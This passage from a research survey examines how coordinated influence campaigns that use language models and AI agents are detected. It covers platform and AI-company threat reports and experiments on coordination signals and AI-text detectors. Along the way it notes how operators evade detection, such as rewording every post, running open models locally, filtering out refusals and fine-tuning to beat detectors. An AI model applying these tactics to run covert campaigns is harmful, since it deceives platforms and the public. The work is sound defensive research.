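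This design could weaken the signals from shared actions. If a supervisor tells 100 accounts to repost one message, that creates 4,950 pairs of accounts that share it. If a model instead selects only the personas that would plausibly repost it, perhaps ten accounts share the message, which creates only 45 pairs. Anthropic described how the service worked but did not release its posts, so outsiders cannot measure whether this happened.

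The case of GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, offers even less to measure. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) summarises internal company documents that leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University. GoLaxy apparently used generative AI to mine people's social media profiles and build synthetic personas for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, partly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers described content that adapts in real time and avoids detection. But the documents may describe what GoLaxy hopes to sell, so they are much better evidence of its plans than of what any account did.

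### Reports of autonomous agents in 2026

An AI agent is a system that operates software and completes tasks without step-by-step instructions. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used agents built on Chinese open models to run fake accounts. The Jerusalem Post summarized the report in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. US officials described these campaigns as among the first in which agents based on Chinese models handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages.

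The Iranian campaign looks like one that Meta had already described. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which summarizes the same investigation, describes accounts that posed as Americans in large cities, posted memes critical of Republicans, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's August report describes an Iranian network that behaved the same way and had about 79,400 followers. That network had only 35 accounts, so most of the "thousands" in the headline must have belonged to other campaigns.

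The two descriptions differ on what the AI did. Meta said only that the operators had used it to make some of the content, as Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) also reports. In the same document, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale. US officials may have intelligence about the operators' software that Meta lacks, or the newspaper's account may overstate how much the software did alone. The network is a firm example of AI-made content, but whether AI ran the accounts will remain disputed until someone publishes the posts or the technical evidence. Fewer details are available about the Chinese campaign, which officials described as an experiment with the same approach.

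The Israeli case is better documented because the company has talked about it. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, bought 10,000 accounts and had agents based on a DeepSeek model run them. Only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to raise their engagement, with little success, and published material for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before national elections. Co-founder Maor Sellek said the work was defensive research and admitted the company should have told the platforms. Posting on both sides is consistent with an experiment, but the Internet Research Agency also did it in real campaigns. Meta said it had detected and removed most of the accounts.

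Since IntelEye bought its accounts, their creation dates reflect the seller's habits. Meta's report gives an example from its fraud work of how such accounts originate. Meta disabled more than 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone in Pakistan had created in bursts, with names that no Hindi speaker would choose. Meta thinks the creator was storing them until they looked old enough to use. Accounts from a batch like this share a creation pattern, even if the AI agents that later run them behave like humans.

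Meta removed a separate Israeli influence-for-hire network of 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The operators had connected it to an AI company's API, and clusters of automated accounts then produced comments that fitted each post to boost the main accounts, a scheme the operators called "Mother-Child". Varying the comments' wording does not hide this arrangement well, because the same "child" accounts keep commenting on the same few "mother" accounts.

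Two Six Technologies, a US contractor, found that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026, and that their operators were not widely using agents to create new accounts. It infers that AI was probably improving the quality of posts instead. But a drop in volume does not rule out automation, since an operator can tell an agent to post sparingly.

### Old signals in networks that used AI

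Every influence network in Meta's August report used some form of generative AI, ranging from a profile picture to automated production of text and video. Several still made mistakes also seen in Twitter's archive. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for its fake news sites, but one cluster of its accounts spread its messages by posting identical text in very quick succession. A Russian network targeting Hungary's election prepared Facebook Pages months in advance by posting ordinary news, but renamed them all at once just before the campaign began.

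Meta caught two networks whose operators hid technical links more carefully. One, an Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan, used separate staff and devices for each of its media brands and kept accounts in reserve. The other, aimed at several African countries, used clean devices and proxy servers, which hide a user's real network address.

Meta found these networks through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, and concludes that behavioural detection still works against AI-enabled operations. This shows only that AI did not prevent Meta from detecting these networks, since any network that AI did help to evade detection would be missing from the report. Meta also used login and device records, so its success does not show that outsiders could have found the same networks from timing and hashtags alone.

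### Threat reports compared with an archive

Each kind of source covers a different part of an operation.

| Source | The operators' instructions | The accounts | The posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's archive | None | All those Twitter chose to release | Whole timelines, except deleted posts |
| An AI company's report | Prompts, in summary | Those the company could trace | A few screenshots |
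| A platform's report, such as Meta's | Rarely | Totals, with some technical indicators | A few screenshots |
| The 2024 US court papers | Evidence from the investigation | 968 accounts | No full timelines |
| The GoLaxy leak | Internal plans | No full list | No full timelines |

AI companies know which text their models produced, information that Twitter never published. When OpenAI finds its model's output in a post on X, it can be confident that the post is machine-written. It still may not know whether a person or software posted the text. The match also doesn't establish how the campaign's other accounts produce their text, since they may use another company's model or none.

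Without post-level data, researchers cannot independently test a report's findings. A researcher can learn from OpenAI's June report that accounts quoted the same post within a few hours, but cannot calculate how many unrelated users would have done so by chance. Researchers also cannot calculate precision or recall, because the reports include neither a full list of campaign accounts nor any control accounts. Meta publishes technical indicators that help other investigators search for related activity, but these do not replace the accounts' timelines.

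The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have their own interests. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it benefits if readers associate opposition to them with China. OpenAI does state in its report that the campaign exploited existing public concerns and reached no meaningful audience. Linvill's search supports the finding about the audience, but outsiders have checked almost no other case in this way.

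### Why careless operators dominate the record

Many of these operations were discovered because of avoidable mistakes. The fox8 operator published the model's refusals. Chinese operators described their work in performance reviews on the servers of an American company that was looking for operators like them. GoLaxy failed to keep its own documents from leaking. In the data centre campaign, accounts with no history all used the same obscure hashtag.

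An operator can easily avoid most of these errors. A simple filter removes refusals, and an open-weight model, which anyone can download, runs on the operator's own computers, so no AI company sees the prompts. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the Chinese "cyber special operations" strategy emphasised locally run models. The operators in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT anyway, for reasons the company could not determine.

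Drafting would dominate the AI companies' reports even if automated accounts were equally common, because the companies can detect it more easily. People who type requests into ChatGPT leave a record that OpenAI can search. Agents that run on a private copy of an open model leave no such record, and investigators can find them only through the accounts they run, a leak or an intelligence service.

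## Tests of coordination signals on LLM-written campaigns

Threat reports lack the full timelines and control accounts needed to evaluate a detector, so researchers use substitutes. Some compare election posts from before and after language models became common. Others let AI agents run a campaign on a simulated platform, or insert a model-written campaign into real data. In all of these studies, the result depends as much on the surrounding posts as on the campaign itself.

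### Two debate nights, eight years apart

*Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) compares posts from the days of two US presidential debates. The first set contains 1,063 posts by Internet Research Agency accounts from 26 September 2016. The second contains 132,923 posts about the election from 10 September 2024, taken from a University of Southern California (USC) collection. Both sets cover the same seven hours of the day.

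They grouped posts with similar meanings and used Jaccard similarity to measure how much wording the posts in each group shared. The Jaccard similarity of two posts is the number of distinct words that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. "Taylor Swift backs Kamala Harris" and "Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris tonight" share four of seven words, so their similarity is 0.57.

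| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 59% | 93% |
| Reposts | 40% | 0.01% |
| Quote posts | 1% | 7% |
| Average word overlap within a group | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Posts with the same recorded time as another, in samples of 1,063 | 91% | 8% |

Cho and Yoon interpret these numbers as a sign that campaigns shifted from mass reposting to writing many new posts on chosen themes, which language models do well. They add that the study is exploratory and does not establish that AI caused the shift.

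The comparison between 2016 and 2024 cannot establish that campaigns changed, because the 2016 posts come from a known campaign, while the 2024 posts come from anyone on X who used certain election-related words. One of the 2024 groups has 1,372 posts about Taylor Swift endorsing Kamala Harris shortly after the debate. Thousands of people and newsrooms reported the endorsement in their own words, and independent writers normally produce posts with low word overlap. Comparing the Russian accounts with ordinary debate viewers in 2016 might well have shown the same difference, years before ChatGPT was released.

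### Why the 2024 posts include almost no reposts

The fall in reposts comes from the way researchers collected the data. The 2016 posts come from a public dataset of 3 million posts by the agency's accounts, which includes reposts and marks them (New, 2018, *Compiling Russian Troll Tweets*). Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, used the USC collection to study X's recommendation algorithm and found that only about 0.3 per cent of its records were reposts. Yet the average post in it had received 8.3 reposts, so a complete collection would have contained about eight reposts for every post that was not a repost. The collectors may have excluded reposts deliberately, or their software may have missed them. Either way, the near-zero figure does not measure how often anyone reposted in 2024.

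The 93 per cent figure for original posts is also misleading. Replies make up 66 per cent of the USC collection, and Cho and Yoon had no separate category for them, so most of their "original posts" were probably replies.

The lack of reposts also explains much of the fall in word overlap, because a repost has exactly the same words as its source. The matching posts in the 2016 groups appear to have been reposts. In one group, 15 accounts shared the same joke about wearing a hazmat suit to a public library. The two headline findings are therefore largely the same finding. A fairer comparison would use the 2016 word overlap without reposts, which Cho and Yoon do not give.

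The fall in synchrony probably has a different technical cause. The 1,063 posts from 2016 have only 334 distinct times over 430 minutes, which suggests that the data record times to the minute. The 2024 sample has 1,017 distinct times, so its records must include seconds. If 1,063 posts fell at random over 430 minutes, 92 per cent would share a minute with another post, but only 4 per cent would share a second. The reported figures of 91 and 8 per cent are close to what chance would give.

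Cho and Yoon also report the opposite change within groups of posts on a single theme. In the most synchronised group of 2016, two of 15 posts shared a timestamp. In its 2024 counterpart, 385 of 616 posts shared a timestamp with at least one other, with up to 26 in the same second. Coincidences are far more likely among 616 posts than among 15, particularly during a live debate. If all 616 had appeared at random within ten minutes, about 64 per cent would have shared a second with another post. Chance would not put 26 in one second, so those posts deserve a closer look. Some may be duplicates, because Li and Gao found that about one record in 20 in the USC collection was a copy of a post already in it. Cho and Yoon do not mention removing such copies.

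A useful study would compare labelled campaigns from before and after operators began using LLMs, each alongside ordinary users from the same dates, and would collect reposts and record timestamps the same way throughout. The takedown archives provide the earlier half of this data, but no public dataset provides the later half.

### A campaign run by AI agents

Simulation solves the labelling problem because the researchers create every account. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents, all run by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a particular hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In each of 50 rounds, every agent saw a feed and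 could post, comment, repost or follow.

Orlando and colleagues ran the campaign in three versions. In the simplest version, the campaign agents knew the goal but not who else was working towards it. In another, they also knew their teammates' names. In the most organised version, they also held a private discussion every five rounds, and a separate agent turned their suggestions into a shared plan.

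| | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plans | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of reposts that went to other campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Share of comments that went to other campaign agents | 48% | 63% | 65% | – |

The first row measures semantic similarity, or closeness in meaning. An embedding model turns each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two such posts therefore have a high cosine similarity even if they share few words. The second row uses the method for shared items that was applied to the archives, with rare posts given more weight than popular ones.

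By both measures, the campaign agents were much more alike than the ordinary ones. Even when the agents did not know who their teammates were, 82 per cent of their reposts were of teammates' posts, presumably because those posts best served the goal. A language model that chooses its own actions therefore does not automatically avoid the patterns that give away human-run campaigns. In their discussions, the agents also agreed to repost each other's successful posts and use the same key phrases, both of which researchers can measure.

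The gap between 0.89 and 0.62 is less impressive than it looks, because ten agents with the same instructions, candidate and hashtag will write similar posts, while the ordinary agents had no assigned message and came from two opposed political camps. Orlando and colleagues did not compare the campaign with a group of sincere supporters of the same candidate, which a platform would need to do before removing anyone.

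They also emphasise that knowing the teammates' names was nearly as effective as joint planning, and call this coordination emergent, meaning that nobody told the agents how to coordinate. But according to the appendix, the prompt for the version with teammates' names added explicit instructions for coordination. The rise from 82 to 96 per cent may therefore partly reflect agents following those instructions. The version in which agents knew only the goal is better evidence of spontaneous coordination.

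Each version ran only three times. This matters little for the differences between campaign and ordinary agents, which are large, but it makes the differences between versions less certain. For example, the share of original posts that used the hashtag rose from 42 to 54 per cent with more organisation, but its standard deviation between runs of the simplest version was 19 percentage points. The tests that found significant increases in similarity compared pairs of posts or agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each agent belongs to nine of them, so the pairs are not independent and the p-values are too low.

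The network was also too small for some measures to rise much. Ten agents can have at most 90 one-way connections with one another, and in the two more organised versions they had already made about 80.

The simulation is better evidence of how campaign agents behave than of how many people they would reach, because a model also simulated the audience. More than 80 per cent of the sympathetic ordinary agents that adopted the hashtag did so after contact with ten or fewer campaign posts. Campaign posts received an average of 0.75 to 1.19 reposts each from ordinary agents, whereas the accounts that Linvill found in the Chinese data centre campaign had received no engagement. The simulated feed offered each agent up to 100 posts per round from a population of 50, so no campaign agent could go unnoticed the way most new accounts on X do. A model playing a sympathetic voter may also repeat a slogan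 more readily than a person would.

### Planting campaigns in real Telegram data

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) combined simulated campaigns with a real audience. They collected 1.07 million messages posted from March to August 2025 in 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where a channel broadcasts to its subscribers. The channels covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. The language model Qwen2.5-72B then wrote campaigns for five, ten or 20 invented channels, spreading fictional stories such as one about a made-up relief group diverting aid. Each invented channel also published ordinary news posts in the style of a real channel, to look plausible. The researchers added all these posts to their copy of the data, not to Telegram itself.

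They made 20 kinds of campaign, wrote each three times, and tested several detectors. For every pair of channels, most of the detectors count the posts that match and correct for how much the channels publish:

w(i, j) = c(i, j) / √(n(i) × n(j))

Here c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n(i) and n(j) are the numbers of original posts by the two channels. Suppose two campaign channels each publish 200 posts and have 50 matches, while two news channels each publish 2,000 posts and have 200 matches. The campaign channels have the stronger link, 0.25 compared with 0.10, despite having fewer matches. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest links.

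The three simplest detectors depended entirely on whether the campaign left the particular trace they were looking for.

| Detector | AUC when the campaign left the trace | AUC when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Same link within an hour | 1.00 | no better than chance |
| Posting in the same two-minute periods | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |

The detector for identical text does no better than chance once a model words every post differently. This confirms what researchers had expected since Pacheco and colleagues wrote about GPT-2. The other two results have little to do with language models, since people can also post at different times or leave out links.

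The synchrony result also applies only to one simple detector, which used a fixed two-minute window and ignored what the channels posted. A detector that gave delays less weight as they grew longer might have done better.

A detector based on overlapping words and short phrases still partly worked after rewording. Its AUC was between 0.86 and 0.93 when the story contained an unusual invented name, because every version had to repeat the name. Without such a name, the AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80.

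### What semantic similarity can and cannot find

The semantic detector counted two posts as matching if their similarity was at least 0.85 and they appeared within six hours of each other. Its results depended mainly on the share of each channel's output that carried the campaign's message, which was about 29 per cent in loud campaigns and about 9 per cent in quiet ones.

| | Loud campaigns | Quiet, reworded | Quiet, in each channel's own style |
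|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Share of campaign channels among the most suspicious | at least 87% | 10% | 3% |

The second row covers as many top-ranked channels as the campaign had members, which was ten in the quiet campaigns. The detector found every kind of loud campaign, including those in which half the channels wrote in English and half in Russian. Changing the language did not hide the shared message because the embedding model gives a sentence and its translation similar lists of numbers.

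These results are much better than those for text similarity in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, which matched posts up to a year apart. A six-hour limit removes most coincidental matches between people discussing the same subject. The planted campaigns are also easier to detect in one respect, because all the channels pushed the same story on the same schedule, while accounts in the archives often did different jobs.

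The quiet campaigns show how misleading a high AUC can be. An AUC of 0.94 means about 6 per cent of real channels rank above a typical campaign channel. With up to 195 real channels, that is up to about 12, enough to fill the top ten places. An analyst who checked the top ten would find one campaign channel on average.

A rough calculation explains the difference between loud and quiet campaigns. If each campaign post has one match on every other campaign channel, two channels in a loud campaign have a link of about 0.29, and a channel's five strongest links add up to a score of about 1.4. In a quiet campaign the score is about 0.45. In one week of real data, the median channel scored 0.14, and a tenth of channels scored 0.44 or more. The loud campaign therefore stands out from nearly all real channels, while the quiet one scores close to the cutoff for the most repetitive tenth. This agrees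 with the detection thresholds of Iannucci and colleagues, under which a group of a given size is undetectable if its signal is too weak.

### Which real channels the detectors flagged

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set the cut-off low enough to catch 80 per cent of the campaign channels and counted the real channels that exceeded it. For loud campaigns, the semantic detector flagged at most 0.3 per cent of real channels. For the quiet campaign written in each channel's own style, it flagged 16.6 per cent, or about four real channels for every campaign channel it caught.

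The mistakes fell unevenly on different political groups.

| Real channels | Flagged by the semantic detector, quiet campaign |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

A channel that mostly relays the same news agencies as its neighbours will publish many posts that closely match theirs. The detector appears to have flagged channels for this habit rather than for their politics, but it still flagged some political communities far more than others.

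The word-overlap detector gave a different pattern during the Iran–Israel war. It flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5 per cent) and 8 per cent of Palestinian or Arab ones. Rates for small groups are imprecise, but the contrast suggests that an analyst would need to check for bias separately for each detector and period.

Some of the flagged channels may really have been coordinating. Antonakaki and Ioannidis know which channels they invented, but nobody has labelled the other 195. State-aligned outlets that repeat one another might be following a common plan, and the test would count each one it flagged as a false positive. The control accounts for Twitter's archive have the same weakness.

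Even for loud campaigns, a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 300 mistakes among 100,000 channels. The actual rate could be higher or lower, because most Telegram channels do not cover these wars.

The campaigns were also simpler than real ones. Every invented channel had two weeks of history, while real operators often use older accounts. The model based the channels' ordinary posts on the day's headlines, mostly from Russian state media, so these posts may have been less varied than those on real channels. One model followed a fixed plan, and no people helped write or run the campaigns, so the test doesn't measure how detectors would perform against operators who react to being caught.

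### When a model also writes the background

In another test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of the real Telegram data with a simulation. Qwen generated posts for 100 real channels, using their past posts as examples, while 20 official and state media channels kept their real messages. The researchers then added campaign channels to this "digital twin".

Every detector failed. The semantic detector, which had found this kind of campaign perfectly in real data, had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.61 in two runs. To catch 80 per cent of the campaign channels, it also had to flag between 62 and 72 of the 120 other channels, depending on the test.

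The simulated channels were too similar to one another because one model wrote for all 100 and they reacted to the same official news. The semantic detector is designed to find channels that resemble one another unusually closely, and nearly all the simulated ones did. Their median score was 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 of their real counterparts.

The campaign channels also published many more ordinary posts in the simulation than in the test on real data, which diluted their message. This dilution probably explains only a small part of the failure. By the same rough calculation as before, the campaign's messages would add about 0.4 to a channel's score. Among real channels, that would be close to the top tenth, so the detector would have struggled but still done much better than guessing. In the simulation, the median score was 6.1, so an extra 0.4 would be very hard to detect.

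The simulation was unrealistic in other ways. A classifier could tell its posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. In a three-month run of an earlier version, 52 per cent of its messages were about Gaza or Iran, compared with 27 per cent of real messages. When the war began on 13 June 2025, the simulated channels posted roughly twice as much about the conflict as before, while the real ones posted more than ten times as much. The simulated channels' reaction was a partial success, because nobody had given them information about the war. However, they are too similar to one another to be a good background for testing semantic detectors.

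Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that if more ordinary users on real platforms write with language models, their posts may become more alike, which would make campaigns harder to detect. The size of that effect is unknown. In the simulation, one model wrote everything from a shared set of news items, whereas real users choose different subjects and models, and often edit the results.

The simulation also showed that the semantic detector can flag ordinary channels that a campaign has persuaded, a problem that planting campaigns in real data cannot reveal. When ordinary simulated channels followed campaign channels, some began to repeat the campaign's stories in their own words. None did when nobody followed the campaign channels. In each of two runs of one campaign, 15 ordinary channels repeated the stories, in 46 posts in one run and 31 in the other. The detector flagged 11 of the 15 in each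 run. These channels had no connection to the campaign's operator, but their posts resembled the campaign's. The order in which channels took up a story might help to separate persuaded channels from campaign channels, though an analyst would need complete records to establish that order.

### Strong coordination and weak detection

Orlando and colleagues found that AI agents coordinated strongly, whereas in *TeleTwin* detectors often missed coordinated channels. Much of the difference comes from what each study measured. Orlando and colleagues knew which agents belonged to the campaign and compared that group's average with the average of everyone else, but they did not test a detector. A detector has to rank individual accounts without knowing the groups, and it fails if even a few ordinary accounts are as similar to one another as the campaign accounts are.

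The campaigns also differed in how much they stood out. Orlando and colleagues' agents made up a fifth of the population and focused on one candidate and one hashtag. The ten Telegram channels were mixed with up to 195 real ones, so they made up as little as about a twentieth of the total, and most of their posts had nothing to do with the campaign. In the loud Telegram campaigns, where more of the channels' output carried the campaign's message, semantic similarity worked almost perfectly, as the earlier simulation would suggest.

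The variety of the ordinary accounts also matters. Both simulations used one model for everyone, but Orlando and colleagues gave their ordinary agents varied profiles and opposing political views, and these agents' posts had an average similarity of only 0.62. The simulated Telegram channels all followed the same conflict and official sources. A single model can therefore produce a fairly varied crowd or a very uniform one, depending on what it has to write about. Before testing a detector on simulated users, researchers need to check that those users are about as varied as real ones.

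*TeleTwin* also left out reposting, the strongest signal in the other simulation, where Orlando and colleagues' agents directed 82 to 96 per cent of their reposts to one another. Telegram's equivalent of a repost is a forward. None of the detectors looked for channels that forwarded the same posts, and the planted campaigns did not rely on forwarding. The poor results therefore concern text, links and timing, and do not show whether shared reposts would still expose an LLM-written campaign. The signal still matters in practice because most of the groups that Elmas and colleagues found on X in late 2023 did little except repost.

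### Bot detectors and LLM-driven bots

Bot detectors examine accounts individually or through their contacts to judge whether software runs them. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 such detectors on 1,907 human Reddit accounts and 1,000 bots run by the language model GPT-4o-mini. The bots' task was to spread disinformation in six news communities while joining in general discussion. The paper compared the results with those on older collections of Twitter bots. The table gives the F1 scores of three detectors.

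| What the detector uses | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 | BotSim-24 (LLM-driven) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity figures | 0.955 | 0.856 | 0.348 | 0.748 |
| Text of posts | 0.962 | 0.870 | 0.475 | 0.305 |
| Connections between accounts, with other features | 0.973 | 0.866 | 0.576 | 0.867 |

The text detector did worst on the new bots. It classified 67.6 per cent of accounts correctly, hardly better than the 65.6 per cent it would get by calling every account human. The detector that used connections did much better, and it scored the same on the LLM-driven bots as on TwiBot-20. Qiao and colleagues conclude that methods that worked on traditional bots perform worse on the new ones. This is true of the text detector, but the best detector's result does not support such a broad conclusion.

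The detectors that Qiao and colleagues tested seem to have been trained on LLM-driven bots, because the new dataset has its own training accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis are therefore apparently wrong to describe the study as a test of detectors trained on older data. A detector trained only on old bots might do worse than the table suggests. The listed training, validation and test sets also add up to 3,177 accounts, 270 more than the dataset contains, so some accounts may appear in more than one set.

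The good result for connections may be partly an artifact of the simulation. The human accounts were records of past Reddit activity and the bots joined afterwards, so bots could reply to people but never get replies from them. A detector that uses connections may have learned this one-way pattern, which would be much less reliable on a live platform, where people do reply to bots.

Comparing scores across datasets is risky. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays and Schutzman, 2023) found that very simple rules based on a few account features scored nearly as well as the best detectors on most Twitter bot datasets, and that detectors trained on some datasets did badly on others. It concludes that the detectors had largely learned how researchers collected and labelled each dataset. BotSim-24 differs from the older datasets in its platform,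 its period and how its bots were created, and any of these differences could change the scores as much as the language model does.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026), a later detector built specifically for LLM-driven bots, combines the text of an account's posts with the account's behaviour. It outperformed 11 other detectors on BotSim-24 and on a dataset built around the fox8 network. In both tests it had trained on other accounts from the same dataset, so it could learn the habits of one operator's bots. The results do not show whether it would recognise bots that someone else runs with a different model.

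## Separating LLM-driven accounts from human-run accounts

The bots in the BotSim dataset differed from its human accounts in three ways: they shared a goal, software ran them, and a language model wrote their posts. A detector could score well by recognising any one of these differences, and researchers could not tell from the score which one it had used. On a live platform these traits often occur separately, so investigators have to ask whether the accounts coordinate, whether software operates them, and whether a model wrote the text.

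### Three questions and four cases

| Case | Do the accounts coordinate? | Does software operate them? | Did a model write the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troll farm | Yes | No | No |
| Scripted botnet | Yes | Yes | No |
| LLM-driven network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary user who drafts posts with AI | No | No | Yes |

An ordinary user with weak English might write a complaint about bus fares and have ChatGPT tidy it up. The complaint would look machine-written, like the posts of an LLM-driven network, even though the user is deceiving nobody.

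Real operations also fall between these rows. If troll farm staff draft posts with ChatGPT and publish them by hand, the answers are yes, no and yes. Their accounts differ from LLM-driven accounts only in who or what publishes the posts, which is hard to tell from the posts themselves.

The next table matches the signals from the archives, and detectors of machine-written text, to the three questions.

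| Signal | Question it helps to answer | Cases it can separate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hashtags, links and reposts | Coordination | All three networks from the ordinary user | Fans and activists share items too |
| Synchrony | Coordination | All three networks from the ordinary user | Random delays weaken it |
| Copied text | Coordination | A troll farm or botnet that reuses wording from the ordinary user | A model can reword every post |
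| Creation dates and name patterns | Coordination | Networks opened in batches from the ordinary user | Bought accounts show the seller's habits |
| Daily and weekly hours | Software, and where staff work | A troll farm from software that posts around the clock | Software can keep office hours |
| Posting software | Software | Some scripted botnets from people using the ordinary app | X no longer provides the field |
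| Order of actions | None directly | Accounts that act like past campaign accounts from other accounts | A model can hold conversations cheaply |
| Detection of machine-written text | Authorship | The LLM-driven network and the AI-assisted user from the other two | It cannot separate those two from each other |

The archives are most useful for detecting coordination. Two accounts that keep reposting the same obscure posts are suspicious whether a person or a program runs them. The simulated agents in Orlando and colleagues' study showed this pattern, as troll farms had. Shared reposts therefore cannot show that a network is LLM-driven.

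Evidence that software ran the accounts is much weaker. Schneider and colleagues found that the Internet Research Agency's Reddit accounts posted again within a minute 25.2 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 per cent for ordinary users, and suggest that some of this activity was automated. But the agency employed people, and half of the 99 accounts mostly started threads, which a person can do quickly by pasting in prepared links. Fast reactions are also common in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's Telegram data, where about one forward in ten came within roughly two minutes of the original post.

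The accounts were active during Moscow office hours, which is better evidence that staff ran them. Activity peaked between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which was 15:00 to 17:00 in Moscow, though Schneider and colleagues interpret the peak as a strategy to reach Americans in the morning.

### How detectors of machine-written text work

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, then choosing mostly from the likely ones. One family of detectors runs a finished text through a model and measures how predictable it was. A common measure is perplexity:

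perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ that of the second given the first, and so on. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 have a perplexity of 2.2. If the writer chooses less likely second and fourth tokens, making the probabilities 0.5, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.08, perplexity rises to 7.1.

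Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used tool for detecting AI-generated text, compares the probability of a text with that of alternative versions. Binoculars compares the predictions of two open models, so its user does not need access to the model that wrote the text.

The other family consists of classifiers trained on labelled examples. They can detect habits that perplexity misses, such as overusing emojis, but they work best on text from models like those in their training data.

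Short posts are difficult because one odd word can greatly change their perplexity. Replacing a token of probability 0.4 with one of 0.0001, perhaps a rare surname, more than doubles the perplexity of a ten-token post. The same change raises the perplexity of a 300-token text by only 3 per cent.

### Tests on social media posts

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested AI-text detectors on English tweets about 11 divisive topics, including abortion and Brexit. In each test, people had written half the tweets before March 2022, and GPT and Llama models had generated the rest. The researchers had fine-tuned some of these models on 800 or 2,000 ordinary tweets, which took at most three hours and cost at most $26 per model.

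The table shows how often each method correctly classified tweets when the machine-written half came from GPT-4o. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | GPT-4o as supplied | GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, default settings | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Classifier trained on the same model's output | 99.9% | 71.6% |
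| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The trained classifier did best, but it needs labelled posts from the operator's private model, and investigators will rarely have those. Posts from a closely related model were a poor substitute, lowering accuracy from 86.4 to 78.2 per cent for one fine-tuned Llama model. Operators can also make detection harder without fine-tuning. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for ten variations of a human-written tweet, GPTZero's accuracy was 62.3 per cent.

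*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a much better result, 100 per cent accuracy for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on a curated set that included Reddit posts. But the set also contained research abstracts, Wikipedia pages and news articles, which are usually longer and more formal than tweets. The perfect score is compatible with GPTZero's 94.5 per cent on unmodified GPT-4o, and is little evidence that either detector would work against an operator who fine-tunes a model.

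In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. Each model received a description of a user, and in one version also five similar conversations from that user's past. It then wrote a reply at the point in a thread where the real person had replied. The researchers trained classifiers on these messages and also tested them on fox8, the network that Yang and Menczer found in 2023. They scored each account by averaging the scores of its messages. The table gives AUC.

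| Detector | One message, imitated users | One message, fox8 data | Whole account, fox8 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Binoculars | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Classifier trained on the imitations | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Averaging scores across an account's messages helps because errors on separate messages partly cancel out. With 20 messages per account, the classifier's AUC on fox8 was about 0.97. If the errors were independent and the scores followed a bell curve, an AUC of 0.72 per message would rise to about 0.995. The measured AUC is lower, so the classifier probably repeats some of the same mistakes across an account's posts. Averaging would help much less with accounts like those in the data centre campaign, which had only two or three posts each.

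Detection also depended on message length and language. On the imitated users, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.92 for messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 for those over 150. It scored between 0.93 and 0.98 in 16 of the languages but only 0.73 in Chinese. The larger of the two models was harder to detect. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.74 on the smaller model's messages and 0.63 on the larger model's.

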